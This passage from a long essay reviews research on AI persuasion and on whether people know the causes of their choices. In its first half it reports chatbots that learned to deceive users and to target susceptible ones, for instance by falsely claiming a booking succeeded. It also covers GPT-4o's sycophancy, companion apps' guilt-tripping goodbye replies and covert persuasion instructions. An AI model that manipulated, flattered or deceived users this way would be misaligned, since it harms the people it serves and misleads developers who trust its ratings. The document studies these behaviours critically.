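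In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users, played by other language models, in settings such as therapy and booking travel. The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate or deceive. Some encouraged users' harmful habits, and some claimed that a booking had gone through when it had failed.

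Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the chatbots learned to target them and to behave properly with everyone else. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose most users approve of honest replies 60% of the time and manipulative ones 10% of the time, while susceptible users approve of honest replies 50% of the time and manipulative ones 90% of the time. If 2% of users are susceptible, a chatbot that is honest with everyone gets 59.8% approval, one that manipulates everyone gets 11.6%, and one that manipulates only the susceptible users gets 60.6%. The advantage over honesty is small, but training can reinforce it if the chatbot can tell the two groups apart.

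The main weakness of these experiments is that they used simulated users, and a language model playing a gullible person may be easier to manipulate than a real person. Adding ordinary safety training, or having another model filter out manipulative replies, sometimes helped but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

A milder case involved real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. People soon complained that it praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had probably weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in automatic tests,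 and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

The GPT-4o case shows that ratings can push a widely used model towards flattery before its developers recognise the problem. They did not set out to exploit anyone's vanity, and the ratings presumably came mostly from people who wanted better answers. The case doesn't show that the model targeted susceptible people, as the chatbots in the experiments did.

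Later studies suggest that the incentive to flatter users remained after the update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. When participants discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model, they became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained its model on these ratings would therefore reward answers that make users' conflicts worse.

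Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the laboratory when they analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for *Who's in Charge?* (2026). They looked for cases where the model might distort a user's beliefs or values or lead the user to act against them. Severe cases were rare, but users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more of this risk. Ratings could therefore also mislead developers who use them to train political chatbots or companion apps.

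### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of skill *competence without comprehension*. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he argued that evolution and computing both produce things that behave cleverly without knowing why their behaviour works. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest, which leaves it all the food its foster parents bring. The chick doesn't need to know this reason for its behaviour.

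A cuckoo chick exploits the reed warblers that raise it. Its rapid begging calls sound like a whole brood, and the warblers respond by bringing as much food as they would bring to several chicks of their own. Nobody supposes that the cuckoo understands what it is to be a parent, so using a creature's feelings or drives doesn't require that kind of understanding.

One reply is that the information about the warblers must still exist somewhere. Over many generations, warblers fed some cuckoos better than others, and this shaped the cuckoos' call. Training shapes a program in a similar way. A system that reliably steers people must therefore contain, or come from something that contained, a fairly accurate model of how they respond. On this view, such a model is a kind of understanding, though not wisdom.

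There is good evidence that the model has to be accurate. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one version of their program against Q-learning and another against a network that imitated people. Each produced a bias of about 74% to 76% in the opponent it had trained against. When they swapped the opponents, the version trained against the network produced a bias of only 55% in Q-learning, and the version trained against Q-learning produced 58% in the network. Dan and Loewenstein found the same in simulations. A static schedule designed for Q-learning produced a bias of 64% in a Q-learner, while one designed for CATIE produced only 53%. A simple rule that put all the target's rewards first produced 55%.

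So the third premise is close to the truth if it requires only predictive understanding, which the network has. If a critic doesn't want to call this understanding, then the premise is false, because the program steered people with only this predictive ability. Dennett thought that comprehension comes in degrees and is built out of competences, so he might not have minded either description.

Dezfouli and colleagues summarise their approach with the motto "What I cannot efficiently break, I cannot understand." Their own results are a reason to doubt the reverse, that being able to break something means understanding it. The program could exploit people's choices, but it could not have explained them and had never felt the disappointment a sad face can cause.

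The program's lack of understanding would matter as soon as the task changed. A con artist who has learned that people stay loyal to whatever first rewarded them can use that in card games, investments and romance, while the program has learned only where to put rewards on two squares. It might be useless with a third square, or with a person who had read about the experiment, until someone collected more data and retrained it. Centaur, which was trained on data from 160 experiments, is less narrow, and so is a chatbot that can talk about anything. Narrowness therefore protects people much less from chatbots than it did from Shannon's relays.

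If the brokerage tests fifty messages, it may well find one that keeps the investor and many others from selling. But that message might have little effect if his brother had picked the share. The brokerage would need another round of tests to find this out, though his wife could have guessed it.

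## What makes machine persuasion work

A message could keep the investor from selling in different ways. "Only quitters sell at the bottom" plays on his shame, while "the company has just won a large contract" gives him a reason to hold the share, if it is true. Either message would count as a success in the brokerage's test, but only the first uses his emotions.

In experiments on political opinions, the second kind of message has mostly worked better than the first. People who worry about persuasive machines often have the first kind in mind, coming from a program that finds and exploits someone's weak spot.

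### Facts and other appeals

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, ranging from small open models to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Each person rated a statement from 0 to 100, talked to the model for about nine minutes and rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

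The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions at random. The simplest, "Be as persuasive as you can", moved opinions by 8.3 points on average. Other choices made the following difference:

| What the researchers changed | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| Told the model to give facts and evidence | +2.3 points |
| Told it to tell stories | At most +1.4 points |
| Told it to appeal to the listener's moral values | Worse than the simplest instruction |
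| Gave it information about the listener | +0.4 points |
| Used a model trained with ten times the computing power | +1.6 points |

Some versions of the system used a person's age, gender, politics and reasons for holding the opinion, but none gained even one point from this. If persuasion depended on finding a listener's weak spots, this information should have helped a great deal.

The models persuaded people more when they made more factual claims. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The claims may not have caused the gain, since the instructions changed other things too. Moral appeals may also have done poorly only because the models made them badly.

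Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. In the conditions the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

The false claims don't seem to have been why people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 factual claims in a few minutes may run out of accurate ones and start including errors.

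### Debate champions and fundraisers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared newer models with skilled people. The 56 debaters they recruited had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They still lost to the models, as did everyone else:

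| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The models had a large advantage in speed. Their replies began almost at once and averaged 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the models' factual claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and they did no better than debaters who had practised against them.

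A short, slow reply also has less room for sympathy, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of facts. But people's ratings suggest that facts mattered more than sympathy. When the models were slowed down, ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much people felt they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while ratings of how well understood they felt fell by about 7. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, values or listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

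Persuasion by facts can still exploit irrationality. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people were hardly any more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of the partner's claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three explanations for why the number of claims matters. Each claim might add a little support, a longer list might be more likely to include an argument a particular person finds convincing, or people might treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. Only the last is clearly a bias, and the data can't separate the three. Someone who believes a false statistic because he has no time to check it isn't necessarily irrational either.

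The same study tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. After a conversation, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. On average, people who talked to a canvasser gave just under 7p more than people who chatted about something else, and people who talked to Claude gave 21p more.

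The researchers had told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve, so its approach was factual. But people also rated it higher than the canvassers for stirring their emotions and making them think they would regret not giving. People who felt convinced may have rated it highly on everything. The facts themselves may also have been moving, as a fact about what £1 buys for a hungry child might be.

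These effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about political issues. The models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also found no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

### From opinions to actions

Facts are less dominant when the aim is to get someone to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Their second experiment, with 9,950 people, compared eight strategies. One used vivid images of injustice to arouse empathy and outrage, and another had people imagine how much they would regret doing nothing.

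All eight strategies worked. Facts about the issue had the largest effect on people's opinions but the smallest on signing, which they raised by 16.2 percentage points. Combining all the strategies raised signing by 23.7 points, helping people plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2, and leading them through a series of small commitments raised it by 20.6. The two strategies that worked directly on feelings raised it by between 16.2 and 20.6 points, so they had at most a modest advantage over facts.

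Opinions changed most among people who didn't already support the petition, while the effect on signing was largest among those who did. The investor is more like the supporters, because he already wants to keep his share. A brokerage that wanted him to keep it wouldn't have to change his mind, so a list of facts might not be its best tool.

### Arguing in passing

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have conversations meant to persuade them. A chatbot in ordinary use might slip its arguments into conversations about other things, where people have less reason to be on guard. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 people who had used the researchers' own chatbot for four weeks.

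For the next eight weeks, one group used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. The researchers then treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote. The covert arguments moved this vote by 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

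One reason is that the covert arguments were rare. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. But the researchers estimate that even among people who received an argument because of the instructions, the effect on a broader measure of opinion was about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation.

The covert arguments were also short. A typical covert conversation that mentioned basic income included 54 words about it, compared with 212 in a typical open one. This fits the idea that persuasion depends on how much information a model gives people, though the study didn't vary the amount of information separately.

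The secrecy only partly worked. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and were less willing to keep using it. The instructions were deliberately restrained. A company that used more aggressive ones might have more influence, but its users would probably also notice more.

### When the user says goodbye

The clearest evidence of machines using emotion comes from companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot. Many of these apps earn more when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play the user in short chats with six popular apps, then sent the apps a total of 1,200 goodbyes. Five of the apps used emotional tactics to try to keep the user from leaving, in 37% of their replies on average. The sixth, a wellness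 app called Flourish, never did.

The researchers then had 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. It gave one of six replies, after which they could leave or carry on:

| Kind of reply | Part of the wording | Further messages | Further time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care" | 0.2 | 16 seconds |
| Hint of something to come | "I want to say one more thing" | 3.6 | 98 seconds |
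| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 1.6 | 63 seconds |
| Pressure to answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 1.5 | 55 seconds |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 seconds |
| Neediness | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.9 | 42 seconds |

Participants also rated how they had felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped explain why the hint kept people talking. Anger helped explain why people sent extra messages after all five manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer. Angry users may have stayed just long enough to tell the chatbot off. Guilt did not help explain any of the effects, even when the chatbot claimed to exist only for the user. People may not feel guilty toward a chatbot they have known for only 15 minutes, so this result may not hold for someone who has talked to the same companion for a year.

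Enjoyment didn't explain the effect either, which is a reason to call these replies manipulative. But the comparison probably exaggerates the power of emotion, because "Goodbye and take care" ends a conversation, while a question or a promise of more invites an answer. Of the people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, about 43% were polite and 75% repeated that they were leaving. A fairer comparison would have included a reply with an ordinary question.

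The hint was the most effective reply and also did the least damage to the company. In another experiment, people who read the needy or restraining reply said they would be much more likely to stop using the app, while the hint made no significant difference. If a company judged replies only by how long people stayed and whether they came back, its app might therefore end up using the hint without anyone having planned it.

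None of this requires much understanding of the user. Everyone in a group received the same one-sentence hint, whatever they had talked about, and when the researchers tested it again, it worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

### The European rule on manipulation

The article of the EU's AI Act that bans emotion recognition at work also bans some manipulative systems. The ban applies when all of these conditions hold:

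1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Its objective or its effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban therefore covers effect as well as intent, despite the word "purposefully." Under the Act's preamble, the harm need not be intentional, and the European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or from human feedback.

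The requirement of significant harm excludes much more. An extra minute on a companion app would hardly qualify, but pleas that kept a lonely teenager awake every night might. The Act separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again whether the harmful distortion is the objective or only the effect.

The rule applies whether or not a program appeals to emotion. A program that deceives the investor with invented facts might be manipulating him even if it never appeals to his feelings, while one that openly gives him accurate reasons to keep his share is not.

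### Replies that seem to care

Machines can also affect people's feelings by comforting them. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) had people compare replies to short accounts of good and bad experiences. Some replies came from GPT-4 and others from trained volunteers on a crisis line. On a five-point scale of compassion, readers rated GPT-4's replies 0.83 points higher when they didn't know who had written what, and 0.38 points higher when they did.

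Other experiments isolate the effect of the label by keeping the words the same. Hebrew University's *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025) describes nine studies by Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues, with over 6,000 participants. People rated identical messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a person had written them. According to the abstract, merely suspecting that AI had helped a human writer also lowered the ratings.

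*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) did not find this penalty. People preferred AI-written relationship advice regardless of its label. But 31% of participants failed a check on whether they remembered the task, so many may have paid little attention to the label.

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose whether a human or an AI would respond to them and were always told the truth about the source. In three of the four studies, they chose a human 57% to 62% of the time. Yet when they did choose the AI, they rated its replies as more empathic than the human ones and thought more effort had gone into them.

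People disagree about whether to call this empathy. The objection is that the machine doesn't share the person's feelings and has no wish of its own to relieve them, and Wenger and colleagues report that some critics therefore consider such replies deceptive. Others think what matters is whether the person feels comforted and understood, and they point out that a machine doesn't get tired of listening.

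*Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a reply to Perry's scepticism about AI empathy, argues that the value of empathy can't depend only on the recipient's attitude. A mother's empathy for her child is valuable even if the child doesn't believe in it. This is a good reason not to dismiss a machine's reply just because people rate it lower when it is labelled as AI. The same argument also counts against relying on high ratings, because a reader's satisfaction doesn't make the machine's empathy real.

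Distinguishing cognitive from affective empathy settles part of the dispute. A model that correctly infers that someone is ashamed has shown cognitive empathy, and its results on emotional intelligence tests are better evidence of this than readers' ratings. Nothing in these experiments suggests that it has affective empathy. Readers seem to make a similar distinction, since Rubin and colleagues found that the penalty came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care.

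Political arguments don't seem to become less persuasive in the same way when labeled as AI-written. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policy moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points. Telling readers that AI had written a message didn't change its effect, although most believed the label.

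Machines can therefore use people's emotions, but the effect of an emotional appeal, unlike that of information, may depend on what people believe about the machine. News of a large contract is equally useful to the investor whoever sends it, but sympathy may mean less to him once he learns that nobody is sorry. Other feelings depend less on the source. The people who stayed to hear "one more thing", for example, knew all along that they were talking to an AI.

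## Whether people know the causes of their choices

According to the fourth premise, people understand the emotions and irrationality they live with. The investor, who sincerely says he is waiting for the market to recover, certainly knows he wants to keep his share, but it is less certain that he knows what makes him want to.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, gave the best-known argument that people don't know the causes of their choices. They accepted that people know what they are attending to and sensing, and know better than any observer what they feel, like and plan. But they argued that people have little or no direct access to the higher mental processes that produce these results, such as how something they saw or remembered affected what they then chose. This is uncontroversial for memory, since people asked for their mother's maiden name usually recall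 it at once but can't say how. Nisbett and Wilson thought much the same is true of liking a person, solving a problem or picking a job, except that in these cases people have an explanation ready.

They proposed the following account of where the explanations come from:

1. To explain a choice, people look for something that would plausibly cause such a choice, using theories they mostly share with the people around them.
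2. Their explanations are therefore usually right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong when it isn't.
3. Even a correct explanation is not evidence of introspection if an outsider with the same theories could have given it.

For example, a man may say he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspect he merely asked himself why people enjoy parties and checked that his worst enemies weren't at this one.

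### Stockings, cords and word pairs

In a study presented as a consumer survey, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had affected their choice, nearly everyone said no, and they often seemed to find the question odd.

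Nisbett and Wilson came across this effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence people with the smell of the garments. They weren't sure why position mattered, but suggested that shoppers may pass over the things they see first in favour of those they see later. Suppose a shopper does this, examining the stockings from left to right and preferring the new pair whenever she can't tell it from the one before. Position determines which pair she sees last, but she never considers it. When she denies that position affected her, she is wrong about what caused her choice, though not necessarily about how she made it.

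*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal Philosophy, uses a similar distinction to defend introspection. It argues that sceptics confuse the psychological causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. It also argues that they mistake reasoning and looking back for introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that few philosophers today consider the causes of our attitudes and behaviour the main thing introspection reveals.

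This may defend introspection, but it gives the fourth premise little support, because understanding a choice in the inferential sense requires knowing its causes, whatever we call the method of finding them. The shoppers, who had just picked the "best" of four identical pairs, also didn't describe any habit of preferring the last pair they saw.

In an earlier experiment, published in 1931, the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together the ends of two cords hanging from a ceiling. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. After each solution, Maier asked for a different one. The hardest was to tie a weight to one cord, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds.

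When asked how they had thought of the solution, people said things like "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. Some people had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord beforehand, a hint he had found to be useless. All of these people said that the useless hint had helped and that the moving cord had not. Nisbett and Wilson therefore doubted that even the people who mentioned the right hint remembered using it. They accepted that the professor had pictured monkeys and that the image might have helped him, but they thought the image, like the solution, was produced by a process he couldn't observe.

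In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), the psychologist Anders Ericsson and the AI researcher Herbert Simon explain such failures differently. They argue that people can report what they attended to but have to guess about the rest. If Maier's participants never paid attention to the moving cord as a hint, they had no memory of using it. Their failure to report it would then be weak evidence about how well people report thoughts they do attend to.

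In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words before a word-association task. Those who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, learning the words doubled the average frequency of the intended answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box.

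The student who says they named Tide because their mother uses it may be partly right, since some people say "Tide" without having memorised anything. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that the influences they studied may often have been necessary but not sufficient for a response.

The results also depended on the question. When the researchers asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected them. Nisbett and Wilson did not count this as awareness because their answers didn't match the actual effects. For some words, nobody reported an influence, while for others, more than twice as many students reported one as the pairs had probably influenced. But a vague question can miss real awareness. In their 2014 critical review, *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks argue that weak measures of awareness have made unconscious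 influences seem more important than they are.

Ericsson and Simon describe a case in which better questions changed what people reported. Several experiments had shown that people learn a list of word pairs faster if an earlier list provides linking words. When experimenters asked informally afterwards, nobody seemed aware of having used the links. In 1966, Dean and Martin showed people each word again and asked exactly what came to mind, then asked how they had learned the list. Most people reported using at least one linking word.

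People also report influences that didn't exist. Nisbett and Wilson had students read part of a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. In another study, a power saw ran outside the room while students watched a film. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings, but 55% said it had lowered at least one rating.

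Nisbett and Wilson had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so these studies can't show how often people are wrong in general. However, the researchers' own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports, so knowing a lot of psychology evidently didn't help much.

### The comparison with observers

People who are often wrong about the causes of their choices may still know more about those causes than anyone else does. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on someone applying to be a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five factors: whether the file said the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers made four judgements about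 the applicant and then said how each factor had affected each judgement.

Other women, the observers, never saw the file. They only answered general questions, such as how much someone's being attractive would affect how much they liked her. The researchers then calculated these correlations:

| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports with the actual effects | Readers' reports with observers' guesses |
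|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Readers knew what had affected their judgement of intelligence, probably because everyone knows that good grades suggest intelligence. But the observers did just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. On the other judgements, the readers' reports were almost unrelated to the actual effects, and the observers made much the same mistakes. For example, expecting to meet the applicant had a large effect on how flexible readers thought she was, but they denied that it had any.

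Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a person's report of what caused their response is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess based on a general description of the situation. This standard is demanding but sensible. A man who says he is sweating because the room is hot is probably right, but his report isn't evidence of awareness because anyone else in the room could have given the same explanation.

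In their 1978 reply, *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson's theory can't be tested. Nisbett and Wilson could say that people who explain themselves correctly have applied a shared theory that happens to be right, and that people who explain themselves incorrectly lack access to their mental processes. Smith and Miller also objected that Nisbett and Wilson hadn't defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. The comparison with observers partly answers the objection about testing, because reports that were consistently more accurate than observers' guesses would count against the theory.

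Smith and Miller's objection to the statistics is harder to answer. Nisbett and Bellows compared average reports with average effects, which can hide what individuals know. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her less, and every reader reported this correctly. The average effect and the average report would both be zero, so the averages would not show that the readers knew how the coffee had affected them. MacCoun (1983) reports in *In Search of Introspection*, a thesis reviewing the dispute, that Smith and Miller reanalysed the data by comparing each reader's ratings with her own reports and found small but statistically significant correlations. This suggests that the readers had at least some knowledge of their own judgements.

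The design of the study also put the readers at a disadvantage. Each reader saw only one version of the file, so she couldn't compare her reactions to the same applicant with and without the spilled coffee. Even the researchers could measure the effect only by comparing groups. In *Self-reports on mental processes*, Nihm parodied the argument that if people fail to identify what an experimenter has varied, they don't understand their own behaviour. Nisbett and Lee Ross replied that ordinary life is no different, because we meet a warm teacher or a cold one, never two who are otherwise identical. If so, the lack of comparisons explains why people don't know the causes of their reactions, but it doesn't excuse their ignorance.

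Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that similarity between people's reports and observers' guesses is a confounded test of whether people have access to their own thought processes, partly because two people can reach the same answer in different ways. If a reader and an observer both say that good grades suggest intelligence, the reader might remember thinking so, while the observer is guessing.

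Later studies tried to fix these problems by having each person make many judgements, so that researchers could measure what influenced that person. In 1980 Peter White had people rate how much they would like 32 fictional people. Those who reported their reasons after each rating were more accurate about three of the five traits than those who reported a week later, as one would expect if they remembered something about how they had made their ratings. But *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) found no evidence for this in White's own data or in a new experiment with 51 students.

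The other results MacCoun reviews are just as mixed. When Wright and Rip had high school students and their parents rank colleges, people knew what had influenced their own rankings better than their relatives did. Kraut and Lewis found a correlation of 0.42 between the influences people reported and the actual ones, but it fell to 0.15 once they allowed for what uninvolved observers would have guessed. In a study by Weiss and Brown, women recorded their mood every day for two months, and things that might affect it, such as the weather and the day of the week. Their beliefs about what had affected their mood differed greatly from the statistical results and were almost identical to observers' guesses.

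### Asking during a task

Ericsson and Simon argue that how accurately people report their thinking depends largely on when and how researchers ask. While someone is working on a problem, she can say aloud what she is attending to because it is in her short-term memory. A few minutes later, most of it has gone. She can then try to retrieve it from long-term memory, which takes effort, or work out what she must have been thinking, which is often easier.

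Asking people why they did something may encourage them to guess at a plausible reason. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, people took electric shocks of increasing strength. Some had first taken a fake pill and been told it would cause trembling and a pounding heart, which shocks also cause. They tolerated four times as much current as people who couldn't blame a pill for these symptoms. When the experimenter told them they had taken more shock than average and asked why, a typical answer was that the person used to build radios as a boy and had perhaps got used to shocks. Only 3 of 12 said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill.

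Ericsson and Simon point out that the experimenter didn't ask people to recall what they were thinking during the shocks, so a person could validly answer the question with a general theory about radios.

They also cite experiments in which people's reports of their thoughts during a task almost always matched what they did. In one, people stated a rule each time they sorted a card, and they put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. In another, people gave reasons for where they had placed their cards, and the reasons fitted the placements on all but 2 of 1,962 trials.

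These results are less of a problem for Nisbett and Wilson than they may seem. Nisbett and Wilson agreed that people know their plans, such as a decision to put all the red cards on the left, and can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon noticed this overlap and thought that any real disagreement must concern people's awareness of ongoing processes. They didn't expect people to be able to report everything either. In their model, the steps of a well-practised skill no longer pass through short-term memory, so an expert may say less about them than a beginner can.

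MacCoun tested whether thinking aloud helps people identify what influenced them. In an experiment like White's, with 146 students, some thought aloud as they rated the fictitious people, some were told to notice how they used the information, and the rest had no special instructions. The conditions also included a week's delay and observers who saw another student's ratings. The students' reports were better than chance, but accuracy did not differ significantly across the conditions. The groups had only five to eleven students each, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

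Another approach is to help people remember. In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), Claire Petitmengin and colleagues accepted that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but argued that a skilled interviewer can make them aware by guiding them back through a decision. If that works, the people Nisbett and Wilson studied were unaware partly because they didn't know how to examine their decisions. But an interviewer may also lead someone to invent an account of a decision, so these reports need to be checked against evidence from outside the interview.

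### Choosing homes and films

Johansson et al. (2006) complained in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* that everybody returned to Nisbett and Wilson's article but hardly anybody tried to improve on it. The most thorough attempt since then is probably *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson et al., 2025), which reports five studies with 1,144 people in the United States.

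In three of the studies, each person made 100 choices between two options, using a table that listed nine attributes of each. In two studies the options were imaginary rental homes, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the third they were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer for one of the films they had chosen. The researchers told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not tell them they would have to describe it afterwards.

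The researchers then worked out what had mattered to each person. In the standard model of such choices, a person gives every option a total value:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Each x is the option's score on one attribute, such as size, and each w is the weight the person puts on that attribute. The person tends to choose the option with the higher total, so a computer can look for the weights that best predict someone's 100 choices. If a woman keeps giving up a better kitchen to get a bigger home, size gets a large weight and the kitchen a small one. The researchers asked each person how much each attribute had mattered and calculated the correlation between the person's nine answers and the model's nine weights.

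Not everybody weighs things this carefully, so the researchers also allowed for three shortcuts. A person might choose by a single attribute, treat every attribute she cares about as equally important, or consider which option is better on each attribute but not by how much. These shortcuts can be combined, which gives six methods, including the standard one. Only 40% of people used the standard method. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did, so they may have marked some people wrong for correctly describing a shortcut.

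The average results were:

| Measure | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation for everyone | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Correlation without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Correlation for each person's three most heavily weighted attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| People who described their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

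People who used a single attribute raise the average because their task was easy. If someone chose entirely by size, the model gives size a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0, so she only has to name size to get a perfect correlation of 1. Most such people named the right attribute. They made up about half the participants in the studies of homes, but only 15% in the study of films. Leaving them out lowers the averages only slightly, so they can't explain most of the accuracy. People's knowledge of which attributes they had ignored doesn't fully explain it either, because they were also fairly accurate about the three that mattered most to them.

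They were worse at describing their method. Most people got at least part of it wrong, though they clearly knew something, because they did better than guessing, which would have produced a completely correct description about 17% of the time. They seem to have known which factors mattered to them better than how they had combined those factors.

In the last two studies, Morris and colleagues applied Nisbett and Wilson's test. Each of 421 observers saw all the choices one of the original participants had made and tried to work out that person's weights and method. Although only the observers were paid according to their accuracy, they did worse than the original participants. Their average correlation was about 0.63 for homes, compared with 0.80 for the participants, and about 0.32 for films, compared with 0.57. The participants were also 24% to 35% more likely to describe the whole method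 correctly.

This test is harder than the one the readers of the job application failed, because these observers had seen the deciders' choices. The deciders must have known something that they couldn't have inferred from their choices or from theories everyone shares.

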